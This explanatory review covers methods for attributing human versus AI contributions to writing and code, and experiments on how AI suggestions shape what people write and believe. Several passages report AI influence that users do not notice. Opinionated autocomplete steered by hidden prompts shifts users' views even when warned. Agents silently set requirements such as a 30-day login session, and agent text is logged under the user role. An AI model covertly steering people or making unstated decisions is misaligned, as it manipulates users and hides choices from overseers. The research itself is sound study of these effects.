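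Siddiqui and colleagues tested the display on 70 people who work with written material, such as teachers, journalists and copywriters. All read the same 600-word essay, which someone had written with a lot of help from ChatGPT. Half saw it in DraftMarks, and the other half saw it with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log alongside. The DraftMarks group answered an average of 4.29 out of seven questions correctly, compared with 2.86 for the other group. On one question, 51.4% of the DraftMarks group were right, compared with 2.9% of the other group.

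The group with the chat log got most of the questions wrong but rated their confidence in their assessment at 5.27 out of seven, not far below the DraftMarks group's 5.81. Publishing a log may therefore make readers more confident than their understanding warrants. The DraftMarks group also missed more than a third of the questions, and nobody knows whether its advantage would hold for other essays.

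Not every reader wants this much detail. In earlier interviews, teachers were interested in students' prompts and discarded drafts, but academic reviewers mostly saw them as extra work. One reviewer was unconcerned about AI in the writing itself and told Siddiqui and colleagues, "I care about AI in the idea phase," which is the phase that a record of wording covers least completely.

DraftMarks attributes text to the writer if it can match the text to keystrokes, and to the AI otherwise. Text pasted from another application therefore counts as AI-generated, even if it comes from the writer's own notes. Git AI instead attributes unexplained changes to the human, so a paragraph pasted from an unknown source would count as human-written in Git AI and AI-generated in DraftMarks.

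### What typing patterns can distinguish

DraftMarks' rule also fails if a student types out a chatbot's answer by hand. A keystroke log, which records each key and when the person pressed it, may help distinguish transcribing from composing. People who are composing stop to plan, type in bursts, and go back to insert and delete words, while people who are transcribing a finished text tend to type straight through it.

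Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures part of the difference between composing and transcribing as a correlation between each word's difficulty and the pause before it. A word's difficulty can be scored by, for example, how surprising it is after the preceding words. The correlation is 1 if harder words always follow longer pauses, and around 0 if there is no connection. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for transcribing. This makes sense, because a person composing has to find the difficult word rather than read it off the page. However, the two ranges come largely from different datasets, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the people or the tasks.

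Condrey also trained a classifier on seven features of typing, using data from 4,971 writers, and tested it on writers it had not seen. Given a pair of texts, one composed and one not, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. The test included artificial imitations of composing, and Condrey reports substantially better results for simple copying. Even so, the classifier misranks about 17% of pairs, so its output is weak evidence for accusing a particular student.

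The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Condrey notes that people writing in a second language may hesitate over difficult words even when transcribing. Motor impairments can make keystroke timing irregular for reasons unrelated to the text. Someone who dictates a first draft leaves no keystrokes for it.

Even a perfect classifier would show only whether the person was putting thoughts into words as they typed. The student who types every word of an essay whose thesis the AI proposed still has to work out each sentence, pausing before the difficult ones and revising them later, so the log looks like any other student's. Someone who types up their own handwritten draft looks like a transcriber, although all the ideas and words are theirs.

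### Estimates when there is no log

Teachers and editors often have only the finished text. Xie and colleagues designed one estimate for this situation, called the minimum human contribution. Other detectors estimate how much an AI edited the text instead of classifying it as human or AI-written.

EditLens, by Thai and colleagues, gives each text a score. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats texts scoring below 0.16 as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and those above as AI-generated. It also reports that "notably" was 27.1 times as common in AI-edited text as in human writing, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. Such differences help separate large groups of texts, but many people use these words without AI.

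*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that AI editing has a less consistent style than AI writing. The paper's 14 general measures of style don't capture overused transition words, but EditLens can detect them because it works from the text itself.

*MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word. It then calculates a score for the whole text:

overall AI editing = scope × intensity.

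Scope is how much of the text the AI edited, and intensity is how heavily it edited that part. Suppose an AI edits a fifth of one essay with an intensity of 0.9, and nine-tenths of another with an intensity of 0.2. Multiplying scope by intensity gives both essays a score of 0.18, but the AI may have replaced an argument in the first and corrected the grammar throughout the second. Word-level scores are useful because a single percentage doesn't distinguish these cases.

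The overall scores from *MixDetect* rank texts in nearly the same order as those from EditLens, with rank correlations of 0.913 and 0.939 in two versions of the comparison. However, the two detectors could make the same mistakes. Tests on texts whose history the researchers knew are more convincing. The overall score rose after further AI editing and fell when people edited AI-generated text, but it hardly changed when people edited human writing.

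A detector has an advantage over a log when a student retypes a chatbot's paragraph. The log may attribute the paragraph to the student, but the detector gives it the same score as if it had been pasted. However, the detector infers that score from wording and cannot recover the prompt, the discarded outline or the order of events. The score can also mislead a teacher who wants to know whose argument an essay makes, because a student who wrote up the AI's thesis in their own words should get a lower AI score than one who had the AI polish an argument that was entirely their own.

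### Retyped, altered and reformatted text

Suppose a chatbot in a browser suggests a short function, and the developer types it into the project by hand. Git AI receives no report from an agent, so it records the function as human-written. If a writer retyped a chatbot's paragraph, DraftMarks would match it to keystrokes and wrongly attribute it to the writer. HaLLMark would do the same unless the writer labeled the passage by hand, but its history would still contain the AI's response, so someone could find the match by comparing the history with the finished text. If the response came from a different chatbot, the history would not contain it.

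According to its documentation, Git AI labels lines that the developer edits between agent runs as human. If the agent writes a line setting the session length to 30 days and the developer then changes the 30 to 7, the developer would get credit for the whole line. Some edited lines may instead be labeled "mixed", since a sample commit summary from Git AI attributes 6% to the developer, 2% to "mixed" and 92% to the AI. The same change can also get a different label depending on when it is made. If someone adjusts the agent's line while resolving a conflict during a rebase, the tool matches it back to the AI, according to the post announcing version 1.0 of Git AI.

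None of these labels describes the decision well. If the login code has 200 lines, one human line is 0.5% of them, but the developer made the whole decision about session length. HaLLMark's rule for prose comes closer, because it would credit the writer with only the altered number and the AI with the rest of the sentence. But it would also credit the writer with a whole sentence that they had reworded without changing its meaning.

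The opposite problem arises when an agent changes only the spacing of a line the developer wrote. A simple comparison of checkpoints would label the line AI-written because it changed after the agent's edit. Git AI's 1.0 announcement lists preserving labels through reformatting as one of the project's original aims, but this requires software that can distinguish layout changes from content changes.

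Under Agent Trace, the reformatted line and the line with the altered session length are both "mixed", though the record can also name the formatting program. The reformatting did not change what the program does, while the developer's change to the session length affected how long a stolen login remains usable. Someone counting mixed lines would treat the two as equal.

A similar problem arises in prose when a writer asks an AI for corrections. If the writer pastes in the AI's corrected copy of their own paragraph, HaLLMark colors the entire paragraph orange, including sentences the AI left alone. DraftMarks can separate changes of tone from new content, and its more detailed views mark which phrases were already in the writer's prompt.

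### The record of the 30-day session

If the agent set a duration to 30 in the login code, the note from Git AI attributes that line to the agent's session, names the model and the developer, and links to the conversation. The developer asked for login there and never mentioned a duration, which is strong evidence that the agent introduced the requirement as well as writing the line. But the note doesn't record whether, or how closely, the developer read the line.

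The note would also attribute the line to the agent if the agent had asked about session length and the developer had answered "30 days". A colleague would have to read the conversation to tell the two cases apart. Git AI keeps conversations outside the project's history, in some cases only on the developer's own computer, so the colleague may have the note but not the conversation.

The record is least helpful if the 30-day login period came from the default settings of Auth.js, because no line in the project sets it and so there is nothing to label. Someone investigating a stolen login could check every label in the project without finding the choice that kept the thief signed in.

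## Tracing goals and requirements through conversations

Someone who wants to know whether the developer asked for 30 days has to read the conversation behind the code. CoTrace, a tool from Kim and colleagues, uses language models to read such conversations and estimates how much the person and the model each contributed to deciding what the finished work should be like.

### How CoTrace works

Kim and colleagues define a goal as an outcome plus the requirements it should meet. For example, a full-day itinerary for Manhattan is an outcome, and "include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement. An outcome can contain smaller outcomes, such as a plan for the afternoon. CoTrace counts only goals that someone states in the conversation.

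The analysis has four stages:

1. A language model splits each message into small actions, such as asking a question or setting a limit, and links each action to an outcome. It labels the action as shaping (proposing goals, ideas or requirements), executing (doing the work) or neither.
2. A second model, the judge, lists the requirements for each outcome. It notes which action created each requirement and whether anyone later revised or deleted it.
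3. The judge looks for actions that influenced each requirement. Influence is direct if the action explicitly dealt with the requirement, and indirect if it only provided context that led to it. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 points and direct influence 4 or 5. The judge also scores later actions that carry out the requirement.
4. CoTrace adds up each party's points.

The contribution of party p to requirement r, in the role ρ of shaping or executing, is

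M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r).

Here I(a → r) is the influence score of action a, and the sum covers every action that party p took in that role. Adding the results for all the requirements gives the party's contribution to the whole outcome.

### Three versions of the 30-day session

In the earlier example, the developer's reply of "30 days" to the agent's question creates the requirement, so it scores 5. If the judge treats the question as indirect influence and scores it 3, the developer gets 62.5% (5/8) of the credit for shaping the requirement and the agent gets 37.5%. However, Kim and colleagues also list asking about a requirement as a form of direct influence. A judge that scored the question 4 for that reason would raise the agent's share to 44%.

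In another version, the developer types only "add login", and the agent says that sessions must end after 30 days. The agent gets 5 points for creating the requirement. The developer's request led to it, so the judge might give the developer 2 points for indirect influence. The developer would then get 29% of the credit for a time limit they never considered.

In the original example, the agent writes the 30-day session length into the code without mentioning it. The judge's instructions exclude implementation methods and "one-off decisions", and accept only conditions that someone stated directly and framed as mandatory. A number in a line of code is unlikely to qualify. CoTrace would then list no requirement about session length and credit neither party for it.

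### What people and chatbots contributed in 638 conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from ShareChat, a public dataset of exchanges with commercial chatbots. Each conversation had at least eight messages and concerned programming, data analysis, writing or planning. People accounted for 75–89% of goal shaping, depending on the task, and models for 96–99% of execution.

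Models rarely set the overall outcome, but their share of the shaping was larger for smaller outcomes and largest for individual requirements. They were also more active in technical tasks, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. Their requirements often concerned technical limits, assumptions about the user's computer or checks for correctness, which users seldom specified. A developer could therefore do most of the goal shaping in a project and still leave security settings, such as a 30-day session limit, to the model.

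The exact percentages may be out of date. The OpenAI conversations were with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newest Google model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How one party leads the other to a requirement

As the conversations went on, more of the users' requirements showed indirect influence from the assistant. One researcher read examples of indirect influence in both directions and identified 11 patterns in four groups. Kim and colleagues then sorted 60 randomly chosen requirements by hand, half from users and half from assistants. The login examples below are illustrations.

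| What leads to the requirement | Login example | User requirements | Assistant requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague goal or preference | The developer wants login to be convenient, and the agent requires 30-day sessions | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| A draft, plan or other material | The developer tries the sign-in page and asks for a "remember me" box | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| A problem | The developer reports being signed out too early, and the agent requires sessions to survive a restart | 0% | 3.3% |
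| A question, set of options or invitation to continue | The agent offers 7, 30 or 90 days, and the developer picks 30 | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Unclear | | 16.7% | 6.7% |

Users most often added a requirement after the assistant gave them something to react to. Many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to specify everything beforehand. But the draft may not have prompted the idea, since the developer may have planned to ask for a "remember me" box all along. The judge can detect only that the request followed the page and had a related subject.

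### Agents that state fewer requirements

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot conversations with records of people working with agents in Collaborative Gym, a research environment. The agents could use tools as well as send messages. They introduced a much smaller share of the requirements than the chatbots did:

| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
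| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, even though they act more independently. But CoTrace counts only stated requirements, so an agent that makes decisions without stating them would produce the same numbers.

A simulation in which language models played both the user and the assistant makes this second explanation plausible. The assistant contributed to 42.9% of requirements when it had to send a message before using any tool, and to 24.5% when it could act without one. Without this rule, it usually sent messages after acting, mainly to report what it had done. CoTrace cannot tell whether the rule led assistants to make more decisions or only to announce decisions they would have made anyway.

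The agents' share looks much larger when researchers count decisions instead of stated requirements. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as what code to write. The 30-day limit could be a planning or an execution decision, since it is both a condition for the finished login system and a value in the code.

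### Simulated users who give vague instructions

In another set of simulations, Kim and colleagues varied how the simulated user behaved. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro took turns as user and assistant in writing, travel planning and data analysis, with 96 sessions for each kind of user. The assistant introduced 30.65% of the requirements with an ordinary user, 69.64% with a user instructed to be vague and uncertain, and 51.47% with a user instructed to steer the assistant, for example by delegating or asking open questions.

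In one vague session, the user suggested that two topics might be relevant to a review of earlier research. The assistant turned this into several firm requirements, including that the section be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Kim and colleagues analyzed the two versions of the environment separately, vagueness raised the assistant's share by about 32 percentage points when the assistant had to send a message before acting and by 18 when it did not. Both figures are below the 39 points for all sessions combined, and the paper does not explain the difference. Real people may also be less vague than a model instructed to be vague. Still, the same models introduced very different shares of the requirements depending on the user, so a figure such as 30% describes a kind of conversation rather than a fixed trait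 of the model.

The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). Assistants introduced and fully carried out 35.3% of their own requirements in a single turn, so users could object to these only after the work was done.

### What participants and graders made of the results

Kim and colleagues asked ten students to use a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. The students rated their own contribution and the chatbot's on five-point scales, looked through CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and then rated both again.

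On average, the students' ratings of how much they had done to execute the goal fell by 1.8 points, the largest change. Their ratings of the chatbot's execution rose by 0.5. Average ratings of goal shaping changed little (+0.2 for the students and −0.4 for the chatbot), partly because individual increases and decreases canceled out. Nine of the ten students said the tool had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

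The change in ratings is weak evidence that the students' first impressions were wrong. All ten saw CoTrace's percentages before rating themselves again, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may have anchored the new ratings. A comparison group that reread the conversation without scores would have helped separate anchoring from real corrections. The survey also gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of execution, which sounds more like making decisions than carrying them out.

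One participant objected that the tool gave them no credit for execution, although they had started from the chatbot's suggestions and chosen among them. In their view, it did not account for "the cognitive work of choosing between the items." A log may contain the final choice, but not the options a person considered and silently rejected.

People also influence each other indirectly. When the students planned a trip in pairs, 14.8% of the influential statements in their conversations had an indirect effect, compared with 25.3% in their conversations with the chatbot.

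In a separate case study, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed two students' conversations with a model about the same assignment. Student A and Student B had each originally received 100 points. One grader lowered Student A's score to zero because the model had completed the assignment, while the other left it at 100. Neither grader changed Student B's score.

The graders made these decisions after reading the raw conversations and kept them after using CoTrace. The tool did lead them to revise three of their four ratings of how much the students had relied on the model. The second grader concluded that both students had done more to shape the goals than was apparent from the raw logs. But the graders could not determine how much help the assignment allowed from a better account of who did what.

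### Errors by the judge model

To check CoTrace's accuracy, one of the researchers reviewed samples from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of the goals it had identified, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures don't account for goals or requirements that CoTrace missed, so overlooking a 30-day limit that an agent had silently added would not lower them.

Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some, the user set a broad goal and the assistant worked out the specific requirements, but the judge mainly credited the user. In the login example, the same mistake would credit a developer who typed "add login" with choosing 30 days.

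Kim and colleagues tested whether such errors could change their conclusions by randomly altering up to 30% of the judge's labels. Three of their four main findings held in every trial. The fourth, that the assistant's indirect influence on users' requirements grows during a conversation, held in at least 86% of trials at every error rate. However, random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a consistent bias toward the user would push all the percentages in the same direction.

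The results also depend on which model is the judge. The default judge, GPT-5.2, traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant had written, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77%. Larger models agreed more closely. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the same requirements as GPT-5.2 and only had to score influence, it ranked the conversations similarly by how much shaping the user had done, with a correlation of 0.84. CoTrace is therefore more useful for comparing conversations under one judge than for stating that a particular person contributed 80%.

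### When the user did not write the user's message

CoTrace relies on the log to identify who wrote each message. Logs are usually reliable for this in ordinary chats, except when people paste in text, but less reliable with coding agents.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, wanted to know how people phrase requests to coding agents. They used *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of recorded coding sessions. They took the first user message from each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871 of these, or 55%:

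- Language models had generated 542. Of these, 523 were plans written by Claude Code itself.
- Tools had inserted text into 273. In 221 cases the tool was Conductor, which had wrapped the prompt in text of its own.
- The other 56 were templates whose source the researchers could not verify, or messages containing only a link or a command.

The 871 messages may include some of the users' own words, for example inside the prompts that Conductor wrapped. But the 523 plans alone make up about a third of the 1,589 requests. That proportion applies only to first messages about two kinds of task in one dataset, and later messages in the same sessions may be more reliable.

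In plan mode, Claude Code writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. Suppose a developer types "add login", and the agent writes a plan that requires login sessions to last 30 days. The developer approves the plan, which then appears as the first user message in a new Claude Code session. If CoTrace analyzes only the new session, it finds the 30-day requirement in a user message and credits the developer with shaping it, while the agent appears only to have followed instructions.

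This kind of error can greatly change the totals because plans tend to be much more detailed than people's own requests. Of the 718 requests that Kim, Gwon and colleagues kept, 64.2% described only the problem or the feature the person wanted. Of the requests to fix a bug, 5.4% explained how the program should behave instead.

Suppose the person introduces two requirements and the agent introduces six in each of three sessions. The person's true share of the requirements is 6 of 24, or 25%. If the agent's six requirements from one session appear in a plan labeled as the user's message, the person's apparent share rises to 50%.

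Removing the plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but it can discard evidence of what they want. According to Anthropic, users can edit a plan before approving it, so a plan may contain their corrections. Some people also stop the agent when they see its plan. Baumann and colleagues found that the call an agent makes when it finishes its plan accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted.

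Messages can also name the wrong speaker. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Each message in a request has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", that indicates whose message it is. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own background information in messages with the user role. They also sometimes added the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!" under the assistant role, although the model had not generated it. Paixão and colleagues warn that a study relying on these roles could attribute the agent's text to the user.

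Coding tools could prevent much of this confusion by recording whether the user typed a message, pasted it or approved it as a plan. For existing logs, researchers need the earlier session in which the agent wrote the plan. In the login example, that session would show that the developer asked only for login and that the agent added the 30 days. Without that session, the plan looks like an unusually careful request from the developer.

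## Experiments on how suggestions change what people write and think

A conversation log can show that a suggestion came before an idea, but not whether the person would have had the idea anyway. An experiment can test this by giving suggestions to some people and withholding them from others. Several research groups have done this with opinion essays, where a suggestion that takes a side should push the writing toward that side.

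### A writing assistant that takes a side

The first large result came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 to write with one that argued it is bad.

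The assistant, which ran on GPT-3, began to suggest a continuation in gray text about 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing. The participant could accept it word by word with the Tab key. Jakesch and colleagues used hidden instructions to steer the model toward one side of the argument. They inserted one before the participant's text and another before the latest sentence, because with only the first, the suggestions followed the participant's view when the participant argued strongly for the other side. With both, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended view.

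A separate group of 500 judges labeled the opinion in each sentence of the replies. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. In a logistic regression, the odds of arguing that it is good were 2.04 times as high for people with the favorable assistant, and the odds of arguing that it is bad were 2.0 times as high for people with the critical assistant. Doubling the odds would raise the 28% to about 44% and the 38% to about 55%.

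Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote 25% jointly with the model, and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About one participant in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post.

Participants who probably already agreed with the model accepted more of its suggestions than those who probably disagreed, so a high acceptance rate can reflect agreement that existed before the suggestion appeared. The measure of prior opinion is imperfect, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about it only at the end of the study to avoid committing people to a position. By then the assistant had slightly affected the answers.

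In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. The posts themselves shifted by about half a standard deviation, more than the writers' stated beliefs did.

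### Five political topics and a list of arguments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. A control group wrote alone. Another group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers set up to favor testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. According to Dolan, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale.

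Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than reading a list of the arguments beforehand, which suggests that new information was not the whole explanation. Unlike the list, autocomplete appears while people are working out what to say, continues their own sentence and lets them accept its words with one key. The comparison cannot show which of these features mattered.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the participant typed "In my view," and the model continued that the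 death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who received suggestions moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and the control group did not.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion. The warnings may have failed partly because people did not recognize the bias when they saw it. Roughly three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News.

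### Influence without acceptance

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. A record of accepted text would show no AI contribution to their essays.

This finding is less secure than the overall shift. The researchers randomly chose who saw suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept them, so those who accepted nothing may have differed from the control group in other ways. The most obvious difference is that they probably started further from the model's position, since people who disagreed with the model in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. That should make a shift harder to find. Williams-Ceci concludes cautiously that mere exposure "may be enough" to change attitudes.

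In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how a rejected suggestion could still have an effect. They sorted the text from 1,291 of the sessions from 2023 into 20 topics, such as loneliness, misinformation and keeping in touch with family. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. When they counted only text that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

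The similarity between the suggestions and the text could partly come from the writer, because a person who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal." But people were randomly assigned to an assistant, and, as expected, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.

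Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each session on screen. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Two others disagreed with the suggestions and wanted to argue against them, so the suggestions had set the topic even though these writers took the opposite side. Another denied any influence because they had chosen not to use some suggestions.

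Other people accepted text with little examination. Two participants read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and started pressing Tab before reading to the end. They were accepting text by default, but this does not prove that it changed their argument, since they might have made the same points in their own words. The amount of accepted text can therefore overstate the model's influence on one writer and understate it on another.

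An agent's suggestion could similarly affect the length of the login session. Suppose the agent proposes 30 days, and the developer finds that too long and types 14. The records would show 14 as the developer's choice. But if the developer would have chosen one day without seeing the 30, the agent's suggestion still lengthened the session by 13 days. The experiments with essays make this plausible but don't show how often it happens in code.

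### What random assignment adds to a log

Let Y₁ be a person's opinion after writing with suggestions, and Y₀ the opinion the same person would have had after writing alone. The suggestions' counterfactual contribution to that person's opinion is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, and a log of an assisted session covers only the case with suggestions.

Random assignment supplies the missing side for a group. If chance alone decides who gets suggestions, the two groups should have similar opinions, habits and writing skills on average. The unaided group can then stand in for what the assisted group would have done:

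average effect = (average Y₁ in the assisted group) − (average Y₀ in the unaided group).

The calculation includes every effect of the suggestions, including text that people accepted, topics they took up in their own words and arguments they wrote against the suggestions. It does not use data on acceptances. It also avoids the feedback problem in the formal measures, because the unaided group's input cannot be a response to the assistant.

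A company could apply the method to login sessions by having its agent propose 30 days to some developers and ask others how long sessions should last. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second ended up with 30 days, the proposal would have raised the share by 50 percentage points. The company could not measure this effect from the first group's logs alone.

### Why an average cannot identify the affected writer

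As a real example, suppose the 2023 survey's percentages apply to 100 people, so that 45 say social media is good after using the favorable assistant and 35 would have said so after writing alone. The simplest explanation is that the suggestions changed ten people's answers and didn't change the other 35 favorable answers. In that case, if we pick one of the 45 at random, the chance that the suggestions changed that person's answer is 10 in 45, or 22%.

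But the same totals could arise if the suggestions persuaded 20 people and provoked ten others into rejecting a view they would otherwise have held. The chance that the suggestions persuaded any given person among the 45 would then be 20 in 45, or 44%. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues are a reason not to assume that nobody reacts this way. The experiment measures only the net change of ten, which many combinations of individual changes could produce.

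The shift of nearly half a point has the same limitation. Everyone may have become slightly more favorable to standardized testing, or a quarter of participants may have moved by two points while the rest did not change. Measuring opinions beforehand, as in the second experiment, only narrows the possibilities, because one person's change over several weeks could come from a news story, a conversation or a different reading of the question.

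It is harder still to tell which sentences the suggestions affected. A sentence the writer typed may develop the model's idea, and an accepted sentence may replace one the writer was about to type. Similarity to the model's text is little help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared the writing of 47 people with an AI's suggestions, in tasks where they saw a suggestion and tasks where they did not. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the average was 0.642 without the suggestion and 0.676 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several other measures, such as shared wording, were significantly higher when people saw the suggestion. Much of the resemblance in meaning was therefore present even when people had not seen the AI's text.

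For the same reason, the imagined experiment with login sessions could not show whether a particular developer would have chosen 30 days without the agent's proposal. If the proposal doesn't cause anyone to avoid 30 days, then 20 of the 70 developers who end up with that number would have chosen it anyway, but the result doesn't show which 20.

### Assistants without a hidden instruction

A company that sells a writing assistant could object that its product is not secretly set up to argue for one side of an issue such as standardized testing. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a strong manipulation to find out what was possible. They also had trouble keeping GPT-3 on one side, which supports the objection, because a model that isn't repeatedly instructed to take a side may continue the writer's own argument.

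Ordinary models have default positions too, though these vary. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 political issues in Sweden. GPT was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them, while Grok mostly wrote in favor of the stated proposition on 50. The propositions did not all favor the same political side, so agreeing with them is not evidence of a left-wing or right-wing bias. These results suggest that the direction of any influence would depend on the product and the issue.

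In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favor either culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favorite food and Christmas for the festival.

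The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, suggestions lowered its accuracy from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Their influence on what people chose to write about is less certain. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, and it appeared in three of the 36 essays by Indians who had them. That difference could easily be chance, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that they could not observe what those three would have written without the AI.

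For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write about three political propositions before seeing any AI text. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's agreement rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing how each one was written.

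Readers rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers used AI. The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. These changes were smaller, but still present, when the model was given the writer's full paragraph. Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

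These changes may show the AI's influence, or the AI may just express people's views better than they can. In about half of the cases where people preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had. Someone who struggles to write confidently may really be as confident as the AI makes them sound. But most writers did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning people about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

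Every writer first wrote a paragraph without AI, so a researcher can compare one person's two versions. This is much better evidence about an individual than a group average, but it assumes that without AI the person would have written the same paragraph again. They might have written something more forceful on a second attempt even without AI.

An ordinary assistant can also weaken an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 55 of 100 people access to a chatbot while they wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who used it heavily than among those who had no access. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison is not fully random. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

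Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. Three models then revised the same drafts, with the same comments, and changed the meaning much more than the students had. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," which reversed the reason but kept the conclusion that America is not ready for self-driving cars.

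The test measures only what models propose, because no one had the chance to refuse the edits. A careful student might have refused that one, but the low editing rate that Röttger and colleagues found suggests that much of what models propose could survive. Both studies concern the text and what it conveys to readers. They do not establish that an ordinary assistant changes the writer's own beliefs, as the deliberately biased ones did.

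### Short tasks, paid participants and later effects

Most of these participants came from online panels that pay people to complete studies. Someone paid $1.50 to write a short post about social media has a reason to accept any plausible sentence to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues found some evidence of this. The assistant's effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and the opinions in their posts differed from the control group's by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes.

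Convenience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although people who write slowly may differ in other ways from those who rush. Convenience also would not explain why answers to the later survey changed, because the survey had no suggested text to accept. Participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

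These experiments don't show how people behave when more is at stake. A columnist defending a long-held position under their own name may resist a suggestion that a study participant would accept. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people had entrenched views. The 2026 experiments extended the finding to more divisive subjects such as the death penalty, but the essays were still short and the participants had been asked to write them.

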